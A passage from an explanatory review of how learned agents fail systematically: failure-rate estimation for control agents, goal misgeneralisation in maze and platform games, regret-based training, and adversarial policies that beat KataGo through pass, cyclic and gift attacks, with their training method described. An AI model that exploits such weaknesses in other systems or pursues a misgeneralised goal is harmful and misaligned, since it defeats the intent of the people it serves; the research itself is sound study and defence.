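where n is the number of tests and Cᵢ is 1 if the agent fails in test i and 0 if it succeeds. The estimate is correct on average for any q, as long as every configuration that can cause a failure has some chance of being drawn. The choice of q only affects how much the estimate varies from one set of tests to the next. It varies least when

q(x) is proportional to p(x) √f(x),

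where f(x) is the failure probability of the agent under test. This is because the variance depends on the integral of f(x) p(x)²/q(x), and this choice of q makes that integral as small as possible.

The square root appears because the outcome of a test can be a matter of chance. Suppose two configurations are equally common, and the agent always fails in one and fails 1% of the time in the other. Under the formula, the tester should test the first ten times as often as the second, since √0.01 is 0.1, rather than 100 times as often, which would match the ratio of failure rates. The second configuration gets the extra tests because its outcome is uncertain. The tester does not know f, so they use the predictor's estimate instead. They draw configurations at random and keep each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability.

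Uesato and colleagues counted how many tests each method needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. In driving, importance sampling needed 750 tests and random testing needed 11,000, about 14 times as many. With the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000, 34 times as many. They had measured the true rates separately with 5 million and 20 million random episodes, respectively.

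They take the reliability of the estimates as evidence that the predictor covers all the possible failures. If the predictor gave some common type of failure a probability near zero, the tester would hardly ever try those configurations. On the rare occasions when it did and the agent failed, p(x)/q(x) would be enormous and the estimate would jump. The estimates would therefore usually be too low and occasionally far too high. Since they were reliable, the predictor cannot have missed a type of failure that makes up most of the total.

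But it could have overlooked a smaller one. An estimate of 40% of the true rate is still within a factor of three, so a predictor that missed 60% of the failures could pass this test. Importance sampling also did better than random testing when Uesato and colleagues set narrower bounds, but they knew the humanoid's true failure rate only to within about 20%, which limits how strict such a check can be.

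Scattered failures with a very small total probability would therefore go unnoticed. Suppose a tenth of the humanoid's failures were isolated quirks in poses the predictor rated perfectly safe. They would occur about once in 1.1 million random episodes, and even less often among the 15,000 tests chosen with the predictor's help. Missing them would make the estimated failure rate 10% too low, an error smaller than the uncertainty in the true rate. The savings in testing show that most failures follow a pattern, but the rest could still be isolated quirks.

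Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method will often underestimate the risk if the predictor wrongly rates some configurations as safe. They mention a few things that help. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the danger, and the humanoid predictor gives higher estimates for poses unlike any in its training data. A tester can also run random tests alongside the method, which at most doubles the amount of testing. None of these makes it much easier to find a rare failure in a pose that looks ordinary.

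### Later tests of the method

Later studies have found smaller advantages over random testing. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained their own agents to park, walk as a humanoid and drive, then used Uesato and colleagues' method to choose 100 configurations for testing each agent. The method found an average of 13 failures in parking and 5 in driving, while random testing found about 1 in each. Both methods found about 1 failure with the humanoid.

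Part of the difference comes from how often the agents fail in random tests. If an agent fails in one random test out of 100, no method can improve on random testing more than 100-fold, whereas an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes leaves far more room for improvement. The predictors were also fairly weak. On training episodes that Biagiola and Tonella had held back, they detected only 17% of the failures in parking, 48% with the humanoid and 12% in driving, partly because the researchers preferred a predictor that missed failures to one that raised false alarms.

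In the parking experiment, all the failures this search found in a run belonged to one cluster of similar configurations. Another search, which started from past failures and altered them step by step, found just as many failures and reached every cluster. Always running the configuration that looks most dangerous can therefore greatly reduce the number of tests needed to find failures but still miss whole clusters of them.

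In another experiment, Biagiola and Tonella trained agents in easier versions of the three tasks. Rerunning the old training failures rarely made these agents fail, with averages of 1, 1 and 2 failures per 100 tests. They then trained a predictor on how close each episode had come to failing and combined it with a search, which found 3 failures in parking, 12 with the humanoid and 10 in driving. As with the humanoid agent described above, the pattern remained after the agent had learned to handle most of the individual cases.

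Xu and colleagues checked the method's main assumption by running the final agent on configurations from its own training records. The percentages below are calculated from the counts they report.

| Task | Earlier failures that failed again | Earlier successes that now failed |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | about 40% | about 0.5% |
| Humanoid | about 41% | about 4% |
| Driving | about 62% | about 6% |

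The final humanoid and driving agents were thus roughly ten times as likely to fail on a configuration that an earlier version had failed on, and the final parking agent was about 90 times as likely. So weaker versions fail in related ways. But more than half of the old failures in two of the tasks had disappeared, and new ones had appeared. Some of these changes are probably noise, since each configuration ran only once and outcomes can depend on chance.

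Xu and colleagues also measured how often a predictor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, which guessing would do 50% of the time. A standard neural network given only the configuration did so 68% to 71% of the time across the three tasks. Their own predictor, which simulates the whole episode step by step in a learned model of the agent and its surroundings, did so 80% to 83% of the time.

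Simulating the episode produced most of this improvement in driving but made hardly any difference with the humanoid. This is probably because the humanoid's starting pose largely determines whether it falls, while a car's failure depends on how it arrives at each bend. Driving failures may therefore look more scattered than they are to someone who studies only the numbers that define the road.

When the goal was a parking slot that had never been the goal in the training data, the standard predictor scored 43%, worse than guessing, and the simulating predictor scored only 63%. What the standard predictor had learned about parking failures was specific to particular slots. The parking agent might still have a general flaw that this predictor did not detect, such as a dependence on neighbouring cars.

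In tests of 50 configurations per run, choosing those that a standard predictor ranked highest found 2.0 new failures in parking, compared with 0.5 for random testing. With the humanoid it found 11.6, compared with at most 4.0. The method also seemed to do well in driving, with 4.2 failures compared with at most 0.7, but that comparison is doubtful because almost 13% of the recorded tracks caused a failure when Xu and colleagues reran them. If new tracks are similar, random testing should find about six failures in 50 tests.

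Predictable failures can differ in kind. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) compared a search that only maximises the predicted chance of failure with one that also favours configurations unlike those already chosen. They grouped the failures by the path the car or robot took. In parking, the second search found fewer failures (10 instead of 14.5) but more groups (7 instead of 5). In driving, it found 5.5 groups instead of 3. With the humanoid, each search typically found only one or two failures, all in one group.

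A policy whose failures fall into five or more groups may well have several weaknesses, although the number of groups is not the number of separate flaws. A tester who always follows the predictor's top choice could miss some of those weaknesses.

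## What do generated mazes and platform games show about learned heuristics?

In the control tasks, many failures occurred where the task was hardest, so ordinary imperfection could explain them about as well as a wrong rule. Mazes and platform games make these explanations easier to tell apart, because a program can generate a new layout for every episode, and a person can usually see at a glance whether a layout is easy and where the agent should go.

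### Failures in easy mazes

The agents that Ruderman and colleagues tested see the maze from the inside, and the search changes the maze's layout to minimise their expected reward. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), an overview of this and related work at DeepMind, describes the method as derivative-free optimisation. The search needs only the agent's results on the mazes tried, with no access to the network's internals.

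Random sampling almost never produces a maze in which the agent is likely to fail. The search did find such mazes, and in some of them the agent failed nearly every time, so bad luck in a single episode cannot explain those failures.

The agent also kept failing after the researchers had removed many of the walls. Taking away a wall can open a new route to the goal but can never block one, so the shortest route in the simplified maze is no longer than it was before. The failure therefore did not depend on the exact arrangement of walls. (This is weaker evidence if someone keeps only the removals that preserve the failure, because almost any failure will survive some changes.)

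Failures in easy mazes are better evidence of a flaw than failures in hard ones. Suppose an agent takes the correct turn at 95% of junctions and cannot recover from a wrong one. It will get through a maze with 3 junctions about 86% of the time and one with 40 junctions about 13% of the time. Occasional wrong turns would therefore cause many failures in the long maze but few in the short one. If the agent nearly always fails in a particular short maze, something about that maze must be triggering a specific mistake.

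A maze that looks easy to a person may be unfamiliar to the agent. If every training maze was full of corridors, an almost empty room could be unlike anything the agent had seen. Its failure there would still be avoidable, but it might come either from a specific bad habit, such as always following a wall, or from having learned nothing useful about open spaces.

Ruderman and colleagues also found that the failures transfer between agents, even agents with significantly different network architectures. So the failures are unlikely to be accidents of one network's weights, though agents that learned from similar mazes may share a gap in their training. Together, these results make a systematic flaw likely, but they do not identify the wrong rule. Without knowing that rule, a tester cannot predict which other mazes will cause failures.

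### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started with a guess at the rule an agent would learn. They trained agents on levels where two different goals require similar behaviour, then tested them on levels where the goals require different behaviour. They adapted four tasks from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. The agents see only the image on the screen.

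| Task | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin at a random reachable spot | Ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
| Cheese maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese at a random spot | Went to the corner |
| Line and gem maze | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
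| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The only reward in CoinRun is 10 points for reaching the coin. On the test levels, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it headed to the wrong place. In the keys-and-chests task, the agent is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce, but on the test levels half the keys are useless. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which it was already carrying. All these behaviours were consistent across several training runs.

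Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck, dies or wanders about. Both produce a low score, but a competent agent with the wrong goal is much easier to predict. Someone who knows that the CoinRun agent heads for the right-hand end can predict what it will do on a level it has never played. A competent agent with the wrong goal may also do more harm. Langosco and colleagues argue that incompetence leads only to accidents, while an agent that pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

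They also propose a formal way to separate the two. Let τ be the path that the agent took. One explanation of τ is that the agent was pursuing some goal R, and the other is that it was following some fixed rule d that serves no goal, which they call a device. Averaging over the possible goals and the possible devices gives

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over goals R,

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices d,

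where η is the weight that each goal or device gets before anyone has seen the path. The policy counts as misgeneralising its goal if its reward is low but p_agt is larger than p_dev on average over its paths.

On a small grid with one goal square, the calculation worked as intended. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was pursuing a goal when the agent walked reliably to where the goal used to be, but only 0.07 when the agent had memorised one route and got stuck after starting somewhere else. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and its result depends on the choice of η. In CoinRun, the researchers simply counted how often the agent died or got stuck and how often it reached the end without the coin.

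### Which shortcut did the agent learn?

The CoinRun results fit at least two rules, "run to the right" and "run to the wall", because the training levels all ended at a wall. To test which rule the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent that had learned to run to the wall should stop there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept running to the right.

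The agent also has a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the policy. The critic had learned a different shortcut from the policy's. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. When the agent ran through the wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached it.

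A saliency heatmap for the critic also highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. A tester relying on the heatmap would have been roughly right about the critic but wrong about the policy, because only altering the wall showed what the policy would do. The critic and the policy had the same training but learned different wrong rules, so knowing the gap in an agent's training is not enough to tell which rule it learned.

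The agent mostly ran to the right, but the coin evidently had a weak effect on its behaviour too. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it by accident on some levels. To estimate how often such an agent would miss the coin, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible, and the agent missed it somewhat more often than when it was visible. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. The cheese maze needed more variety in training. They placed the cheese at random within a region of the top right corner, and the agent still relied on location until that region was quite large.

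### Tests built from a guess

Langosco and colleagues found these failures by hypothesizing what goal each agent would learn, not by blind search. They modified the games' level generators so that pursuing that goal in the test levels would lead to different behavior from pursuing the intended one. Evan Hubinger proposed the idea for the cheese maze, and in 2019 Matthew Barnett suggested the keys-and-chests task, both before these agents existed.

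This is very good evidence that systematic flaws exist, because people described a class of failures before the agents failed in that way. Explanations that come after a failure is known are often wrong.

It is much weaker evidence of how common such flaws are. The researchers designed both the training levels and the tests, so they created the mismatch that made the agents fail. When the coin is always at the end of the level, training does little to favor a policy that seeks the coin over one that seeks the end.

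They also wanted clear examples, which can take some work to produce. In the online discussion *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, one of the researchers behind a similar demonstration recalls adjusting the set-up "quite a bit" before the results were fairly clean. The agent was meant to learn to collect shields to defend itself against monsters, but at first it just ran away from the monsters, so the researchers made them faster. In another version, the agent moved around somewhat randomly. Readers of the finished paper see the wrong goal but not the messier failures that came before it. Failures found by blind search may well look more like the messy ones.

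### Looking for the rule inside the network

If a policy follows a wrong rule, something in its network should implement that rule. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for it in one of the cheese-maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent, a network with 3.5 million parameters, was trained on mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right.

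In 5,239 mazes, the agent had to choose at some junction between the way to the cheese and the way to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so the rule "go to the corner" describes its behaviour poorly. In some of the others, it reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the agent's choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, and the walking distance from the junction to the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the junction still mattered after controlling for the walking distance, so nearby cheese seemed to attract the agent even when walls made the route long. The findings were mostly the same in more than a dozen other networks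 trained with different cheese regions.

So the agent's failures follow a pattern that one can state in advance, but the pattern is conditional and still mispredicts the outcome in more than one maze in six. Those outcomes might depend on features nobody has measured, or on details that follow no general rule.

Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By looking at the grids, they found 11 channels that were active at the position of the cheese. They used three tests to check whether these channels affect the agent's choices.

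1. They replaced the activity of the 11 channels with activity recorded in another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, this changed the agent's preferred move at the junction in 40% of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed the move in 11%. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry something else.
2. They raised a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers in the layer. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze as if the cheese were there. It went most readily to places near its usual path to the top right corner.
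3. They recorded how the layer's activity changes when cheese is added to a maze, and subtracted this difference while the agent was running. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect.

The second test also showed that parts of the network other than the 11 channels respond to cheese. Mini and colleagues measured how strongly the agent favoured each step on the direct route to a chosen square, averaged over all the squares in 13 by 13 mazes. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel, 0.695 when they edited all 11, and higher still when they put real cheese on the square.

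The explanation has a larger gap, because the 11 channels serve the intended goal of finding the cheese, while the flaw is the agent's tendency to go to the corner. To study that tendency, the researchers compared the layer's activity in a maze with its activity in an altered copy whose top right point was higher up. Adding the difference made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. The study gives good evidence that the network contains separate mechanisms for the two goals, but it does not locate a single cause whose removal would stop the failures.

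### Training on the mazes with the most regret

The 2% result in CoinRun suggests a remedy, which is to train on more of the levels where the two goals differ. Those levels may be very rare, and the designer may not know what the wrong goal is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore studied training methods that search for such levels automatically. The searches look for levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible result and the policy's own result. For a policy π and a configuration x,

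G(π; x) = max V(π′; x) − V(π; x),

where V is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, and the maximum is over all policies π′.

A search for low scores can turn up mazes that are impossible or hard for every policy. Regret is zero in the first case, because the best policy also scores nothing, and small in the second. It is large when the agent walks past cheese it could easily have reached.

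Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed distribution of levels, while minimax-regret training minimises regret on the worst distribution an adversary could choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the choice of objective matters when training is only approximate, as it always is in practice. Suppose rewards are scaled so that totals lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at a policy within ε of its objective's best value. Call a level revealing if a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal can fall more than C short of the best result there. On all other levels, perfectly pursuing the wrong goal also achieves the right one. Let α be the share of revealing levels in training and β their share in later use.

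A policy that always pursues the wrong goal then loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each revealing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if 1 training level in 1,000 is revealing, a policy could fail on every revealing level and still come within 0.001 of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, ordinary training may stop at such a policy, which can lose more than βC on average in later use. The theorem shows that such a policy can exist, but not that training will find it.

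Minimax-regret training rules out high regret on any level that the adversary could have chosen, but guarantees nothing about other levels. The proof assumes that the policy sees the whole configuration, so some policy is optimal on every level and has a maximum regret of zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε on every one of these levels, and therefore on any mixture of them.

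Real training methods only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of them in three small grid mazes: one with cheese usually in the top left corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. The simpler method, PLR, samples levels, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the levels it keeps. Each method estimated regret by comparing the agent's current result on a level with either the best it had ever achieved there or the true best result, which a separate program calculated.

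The researchers varied the share of revealing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the agents only on revealing levels. With ordinary training, the agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and keys tasks until about 10% of the levels were revealing, but in the dish task 1% was enough to prevent this. In the corner task, 1% was also enough for every regret-based method. ACCEL with the calculated best result did well in all three tasks, even with just 1 revealing level in 100,000.

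The searches selected levels only by estimated regret, with no information about which levels were revealing. In almost every case, they still picked revealing levels much more often than random sampling would have. This experiment therefore combined a blind search, which Ruderman and colleagues had, with a known rule behind the failures, which Langosco and colleagues had. Each of those earlier experiments had only one of the two. However, the researchers had built these mazes around one particular flaw, so there was already a systematic flaw to find.

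Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent from each training set-up with the cheese at 122 different positions in the same maze. Agents trained with better methods or more revealing levels reached the cheese at a larger share of the positions. A policy can therefore pursue the right goal in part of the maze and the wrong one elsewhere, much like the agent Mini and colleagues studied.

The regret-based method PLR can only repeat levels it has already sampled, so it cannot help if revealing levels never occur, and it works poorly if they are extremely rare. ACCEL, another regret-based method, had the same limitation in the main experiments because its changes never turned an ordinary level into a revealing one. With changes that could do this, ACCEL prevented the wrong goal even when the original training levels included no revealing ones.

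On the keys task, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the agent's own best result. Chests are scarce on the revealing levels of this task, so an agent rarely gets a high score there by luck. Its best result so far is then low, and its estimated regret is small even though it could have done much better. The search therefore passes over the levels it needs.

Calculating the true best result solves this in a small maze, but an exact solver is seldom available for more complex tasks. The approach also requires the reward to be correct on the unusual levels. This is easy to guarantee when the goal is a piece of cheese, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that in practice designers may misspecify the reward in exactly these rare cases.

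## Why do superhuman Go programs lose to weak opponents?

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than any human player. One opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although human beginners can beat it. This search found a serious weakness that the researchers had not guessed, whereas the tests on CoinRun and the cheese maze used levels built around the researchers' guesses about what an agent would learn.

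### The rules that matter here

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to it are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. Players usually make a group safe by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called eyes. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone played into either one would have no liberties. A group that cannot escape capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

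A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer programs usually play under rules that don't require this agreement. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an empty area counted for a player only if none of the opponent's stones bordered it, so a player could lose the territory around a dead stone left on the board. The only exception was territory so secure that its owner would keep it even if they passed on every turn.

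Finally, no player may recreate an earlier board position. This rule, called superko, prevents endless loops of capture and recapture.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue, and each position it examines counts as one visit. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked plays like a top-100 European player without search, and that with somewhat more than 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

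KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues kept most of that training process but froze one player and replaced the other with a new network, the adversary.

1. The adversary starts with random weights and a much smaller network than KataGo's. It learns only from its own turns, so it does not simply learn to copy KataGo.
2. To choose a move, the adversary searches ahead as KataGo does. But wherever it would be KataGo's turn, it runs KataGo's own network and picks a move from the output. It therefore plans around what KataGo will probably do, which may be very different from what a good player would do. This requires running KataGo's network on any position, but not reading its weights.
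3. A random network would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little. The adversary therefore begins against an early, weak version and moves on to a later one whenever it wins more than half its games. In the longest training run, Wang and colleagues then raised KataGo's visits step by step to 131,072.

The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player, and cannot edit the board.

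This method has produced three quite different attacks. Wang and colleagues found the pass and cyclic attacks. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found the gift attack against a later version of KataGo.

| Attack | KataGo's mistake | Adversary's win rate, by KataGo's visits | Cost of training, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Ends the game when it is behind on the official count | 99.9% with no search, 15% at 8 visits | About 0.1% |
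| Cyclic | Lets the opponent capture a large ring-shaped group | 100% with no search, 97.3% at 4,096, 82% at 1 million, 72% at 10 million | 10% to 14% |
| Gift | Gives away two stones and cannot recapture | 91% at 512, far lower above 1,024 | 6% |

The rates at 1 million and 10 million visits come from only 50 games each, since 10 million visits can take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The compute for the cyclic attack is given as a range because the two papers estimate KataGo's own training compute differently. The search took a lot of compute by either estimate. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited these weaknesses before.

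If the adversaries were simply stronger Go players than KataGo, their wins would be little evidence of a flaw. To rule this out, an author who was a novice at Go played both the pass adversary and the cyclic adversary, and won. Wang and colleagues also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about the level of a novice. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals. The adversary was at some disadvantage against humans because it still predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, but the researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much.

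### The pass attack

The pass adversary secures one corner of the board and leaves dead stones scattered inside KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passes, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. Because the dead stones are still on the board, KataGo gets no points for the territory around them, and the adversary wins with the points from its corner.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games, in which KataGo played without search. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After its last stone, it predicted a win by 135 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by 86.

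The failure is real under the rules used, but it would do no harm in an ordinary game against a person, because KataGo would have won under the human convention of removing dead stones. Some observers suggested that KataGo passed because it had learned to play in a human way. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its optional features for playing with people, that its network receives the scoring rules as an input, and that it had trained under these rules. However, it had also trained under many other rule sets. KataGo's developer put the share of training under these rules at a few percent, or perhaps 10% to 20% if one includes rule sets that differ only in details that should not matter here, such as whether players may capture their own stones.

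The failure also extends well beyond games against the one adversary. A version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random and passed when passing would win. The later version did better against random play, but still lost 45% of its games as Black to an opponent playing random moves near the edge of the board.

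To stop the attack, the researchers added a rule to KataGo's code that forbids passing while it has any legal move outside its own secure territory. The pass adversary then lost every game, which confirms that KataGo had lost the earlier games because it passed. The rule blocks the harmful action but does not correct the network's misjudgement.

The patch also created a new weakness. In a position called seki, whichever side plays first in the contested area loses its stones there, so passing may be the best choice. The patched program can't pass in such a position, so it has to play and lose its stones. Another adversary learned to set up these positions, and it beat the patched program but lost to the original. This flaw is systematic, because anyone who knows both the patch and seki could have predicted it.

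### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues ran the training again with passing blocked, and the new adversary found a way to win that also works on the unpatched program. Co-author Kellin Pelrine is an expert Go player. An expert's analysis of the adversary's games shows a consistent pattern.

1. The adversary places a small group in one part of the board, which looks dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it stays near the edges and lets KataGo take the centre.
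2. KataGo surrounds the small group. Its surrounding stones link up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. In one game this took more than 100 moves.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which decides the game.

For most of this time KataGo could easily save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it. A player with only a few months' experience might find the right move. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply just one move before the ring is captured.

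The adversary gives up nearly everything else for this one capture. The researchers' web page *Cyclic attack* shows ten sample games at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

Searching further ahead helps less than one might expect because the search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. Unless it looks far enough to see the capture itself, it mostly finds positions that the network wrongly rates as safe. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo 500,000 visits in ten positions where it had made its decisive mistake with 1,600, and it chose a winning move in eight of them.

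However, the adversary can adapt to this. After training against more search, it won with traps that KataGo last had a chance to escape about 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 for an older version. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

### Does the network count round the ring?

David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed an explanation based on its convolutional network. Each layer of such a network combines the information at a point with information from the points immediately around it, so information about one end of a long group can reach the other end only through many layers. Wu suggests that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties along the way.

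A simplified version with messages travelling in one direction shows what would go wrong. Number the stones of a group in order, let ℓᵢ be the number of liberties that stone i adds, and let mᵢ(t) be the count at stone i after t layers, starting from zero. Then

mᵢ(t + 1) = ℓᵢ + mᵢ₋₁(t).

If the group is a line of n stones, the first stone has no predecessor, so it contributes only its own liberties. After n layers the count at the last stone equals the true total, and further layers don't change it. The same method works for a group with branches, as long as the branches don't form a loop.

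In a ring, every stone has a predecessor, so the messages keep going round and the count keeps growing. In a ring of 20 stones with 3 liberties in total, each stone has the correct count of 3 after 20 layers. After 60 layers, the messages have gone round three times and the count is 9, so a group on the verge of capture would look quite safe.

To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn and uses more of its capacity. Training gives it little reason to do so. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 natural games. Posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he made much the same argument and added that even when the method miscounts, the group is often alive anyway. If he is right, this is a clear case of a misgeneralised heuristic, since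 the shortcut works in nearly all natural games but fails in positions that an opponent can create on purpose.

#### Evidence for the explanation

Editing positions gives good evidence that the ring matters. Wu found that KataGo no longer misjudges the position when he breaks the ring but keeps the other important features, such as the surrounded group inside. Wang and colleagues made similar pairs of positions by changing or moving one or two stones. The edits didn't affect any group's safety or liberties, or the best next moves, and they changed the score by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo judged the two positions very differently.

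Wu says he had tested two other Go programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, a couple of years earlier and found that both often misjudged ring-shaped groups. Wang and colleagues learned of this only after training their adversary, and nobody had known that an opponent could reliably force such positions. Their search independently found a class of failures that Wu had already described, which would be unlikely if the failures were isolated quirks.

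Wang and colleagues then compared the network's internal activity on a position containing a ring with its activity on a nearly identical position where the ring was broken. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board, and no earlier layer showed a comparable difference. The same channels stood out in a comparison of the original network with a version later trained on ring positions. As a control, the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels showed nothing unusual.

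#### What remains unproved

These channels respond to whatever changes when a ring breaks, but they may not cause the misjudgement. The original and retrained networks begin to differ noticeably around layers 16 to 22, and Wang and colleagues say that layer 26 may not be the root of the problem. A channel that changes over the whole board could reflect who the network expects to win. That would also fit the control, where moving the stone did not affect the state of the game. A stronger test would be to alter these channels directly and see whether KataGo then judged rings correctly, but the study did not do this, and it examined only a few pairs of positions.

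The idea that KataGo miscounts liberties also has a problem. Ordinary code counts them and supplies the results to KataGo's network as an input, so the network doesn't need to count them itself. But it may still miscount something related, such as how many moves an opponent would need to capture a group. Wu's forum version of the hypothesis mentions eyes as well as liberties, and eyes would fit particularly well. Two eyes normally make a group safe, so a network that counted one eye twice would treat a vulnerable ring as uncapturable.

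Wu says he is more than 70% confident that his explanation is broadly right, and in another comment he calls it a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation". Nobody has yet identified the counting procedure in the network.

This gap matters less for deciding whether the flaw is systematic. Testers can apply the rule "KataGo misjudges large rings" to positions nobody has tried, and the rule predicts failures well whether or not messages really circulate. The mechanism matters more for learning which other shapes cause the same error or how to repair it.

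### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues attacked a December 2023 version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions for a year. To encourage a new approach, they started from an early copy of the cyclic adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. It found a trap that depends on superko and takes only three moves.

1. KataGo adds a second stone to a lone one, although the adversary can capture the pair.
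2. The adversary captures both stones by placing one of its own.
3. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return. But this would recreate the position from before the first step, so superko forbids it.

The adversary arranges the board so that the exchange also brings one of its dead groups back to life, which can change who wins. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under superko, and its network has an input that marks the moves superko forbids. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without superko.

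Wu found that the network's raw outputs for these positions stay the same when he changes the superko setting. The exact form of the rule almost never affects the best move. Similar shapes also come up fairly often in normal games, where the moves occur in a different order and the gift is harmless. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from those cases and treats the shape as safe in the one situation where it is not.

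This would also be a misgeneralised heuristic, but a much narrower one than the misjudgement of rings. It should cause failures only when the shape, the order of moves and the rule all occur together. The explanation is also supported by less evidence, mainly Wu's check of the outputs and his knowledge of which shapes are common.

The trap is so short that a moderate amount of search usually exposes it, and the adversary's win rate falls steeply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine copied the attack successfully against KataGo without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The attack requires KataGo to search enough to rate the offered gain highly but not enough to find what follows, and a person cannot control this balance very precisely. With a ring of stones, by contrast, the attacker can arrange for the decisive mistake to come almost any number of moves before the capture.

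### Does the weakness transfer to other programs?

Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Even the best human players almost never beat these programs at such settings, so a novice-level opponent should win almost no games. But the same adversary beat KataGo almost every time, so one could reasonably conclude that most of what it had learned was specific to KataGo.

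But to win, the adversary needs a program that both misjudges rings and plays the moves that let a ring form. It was trained to steer KataGo, and it kept predicting KataGo's moves even when it faced a different program. Wu tested the misjudgement separately by setting up ring positions in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged them about as badly as KataGo. The flaw therefore transfers much better than the attack, so a transferred adversary's win rate can greatly understate how widely programs share a flaw.

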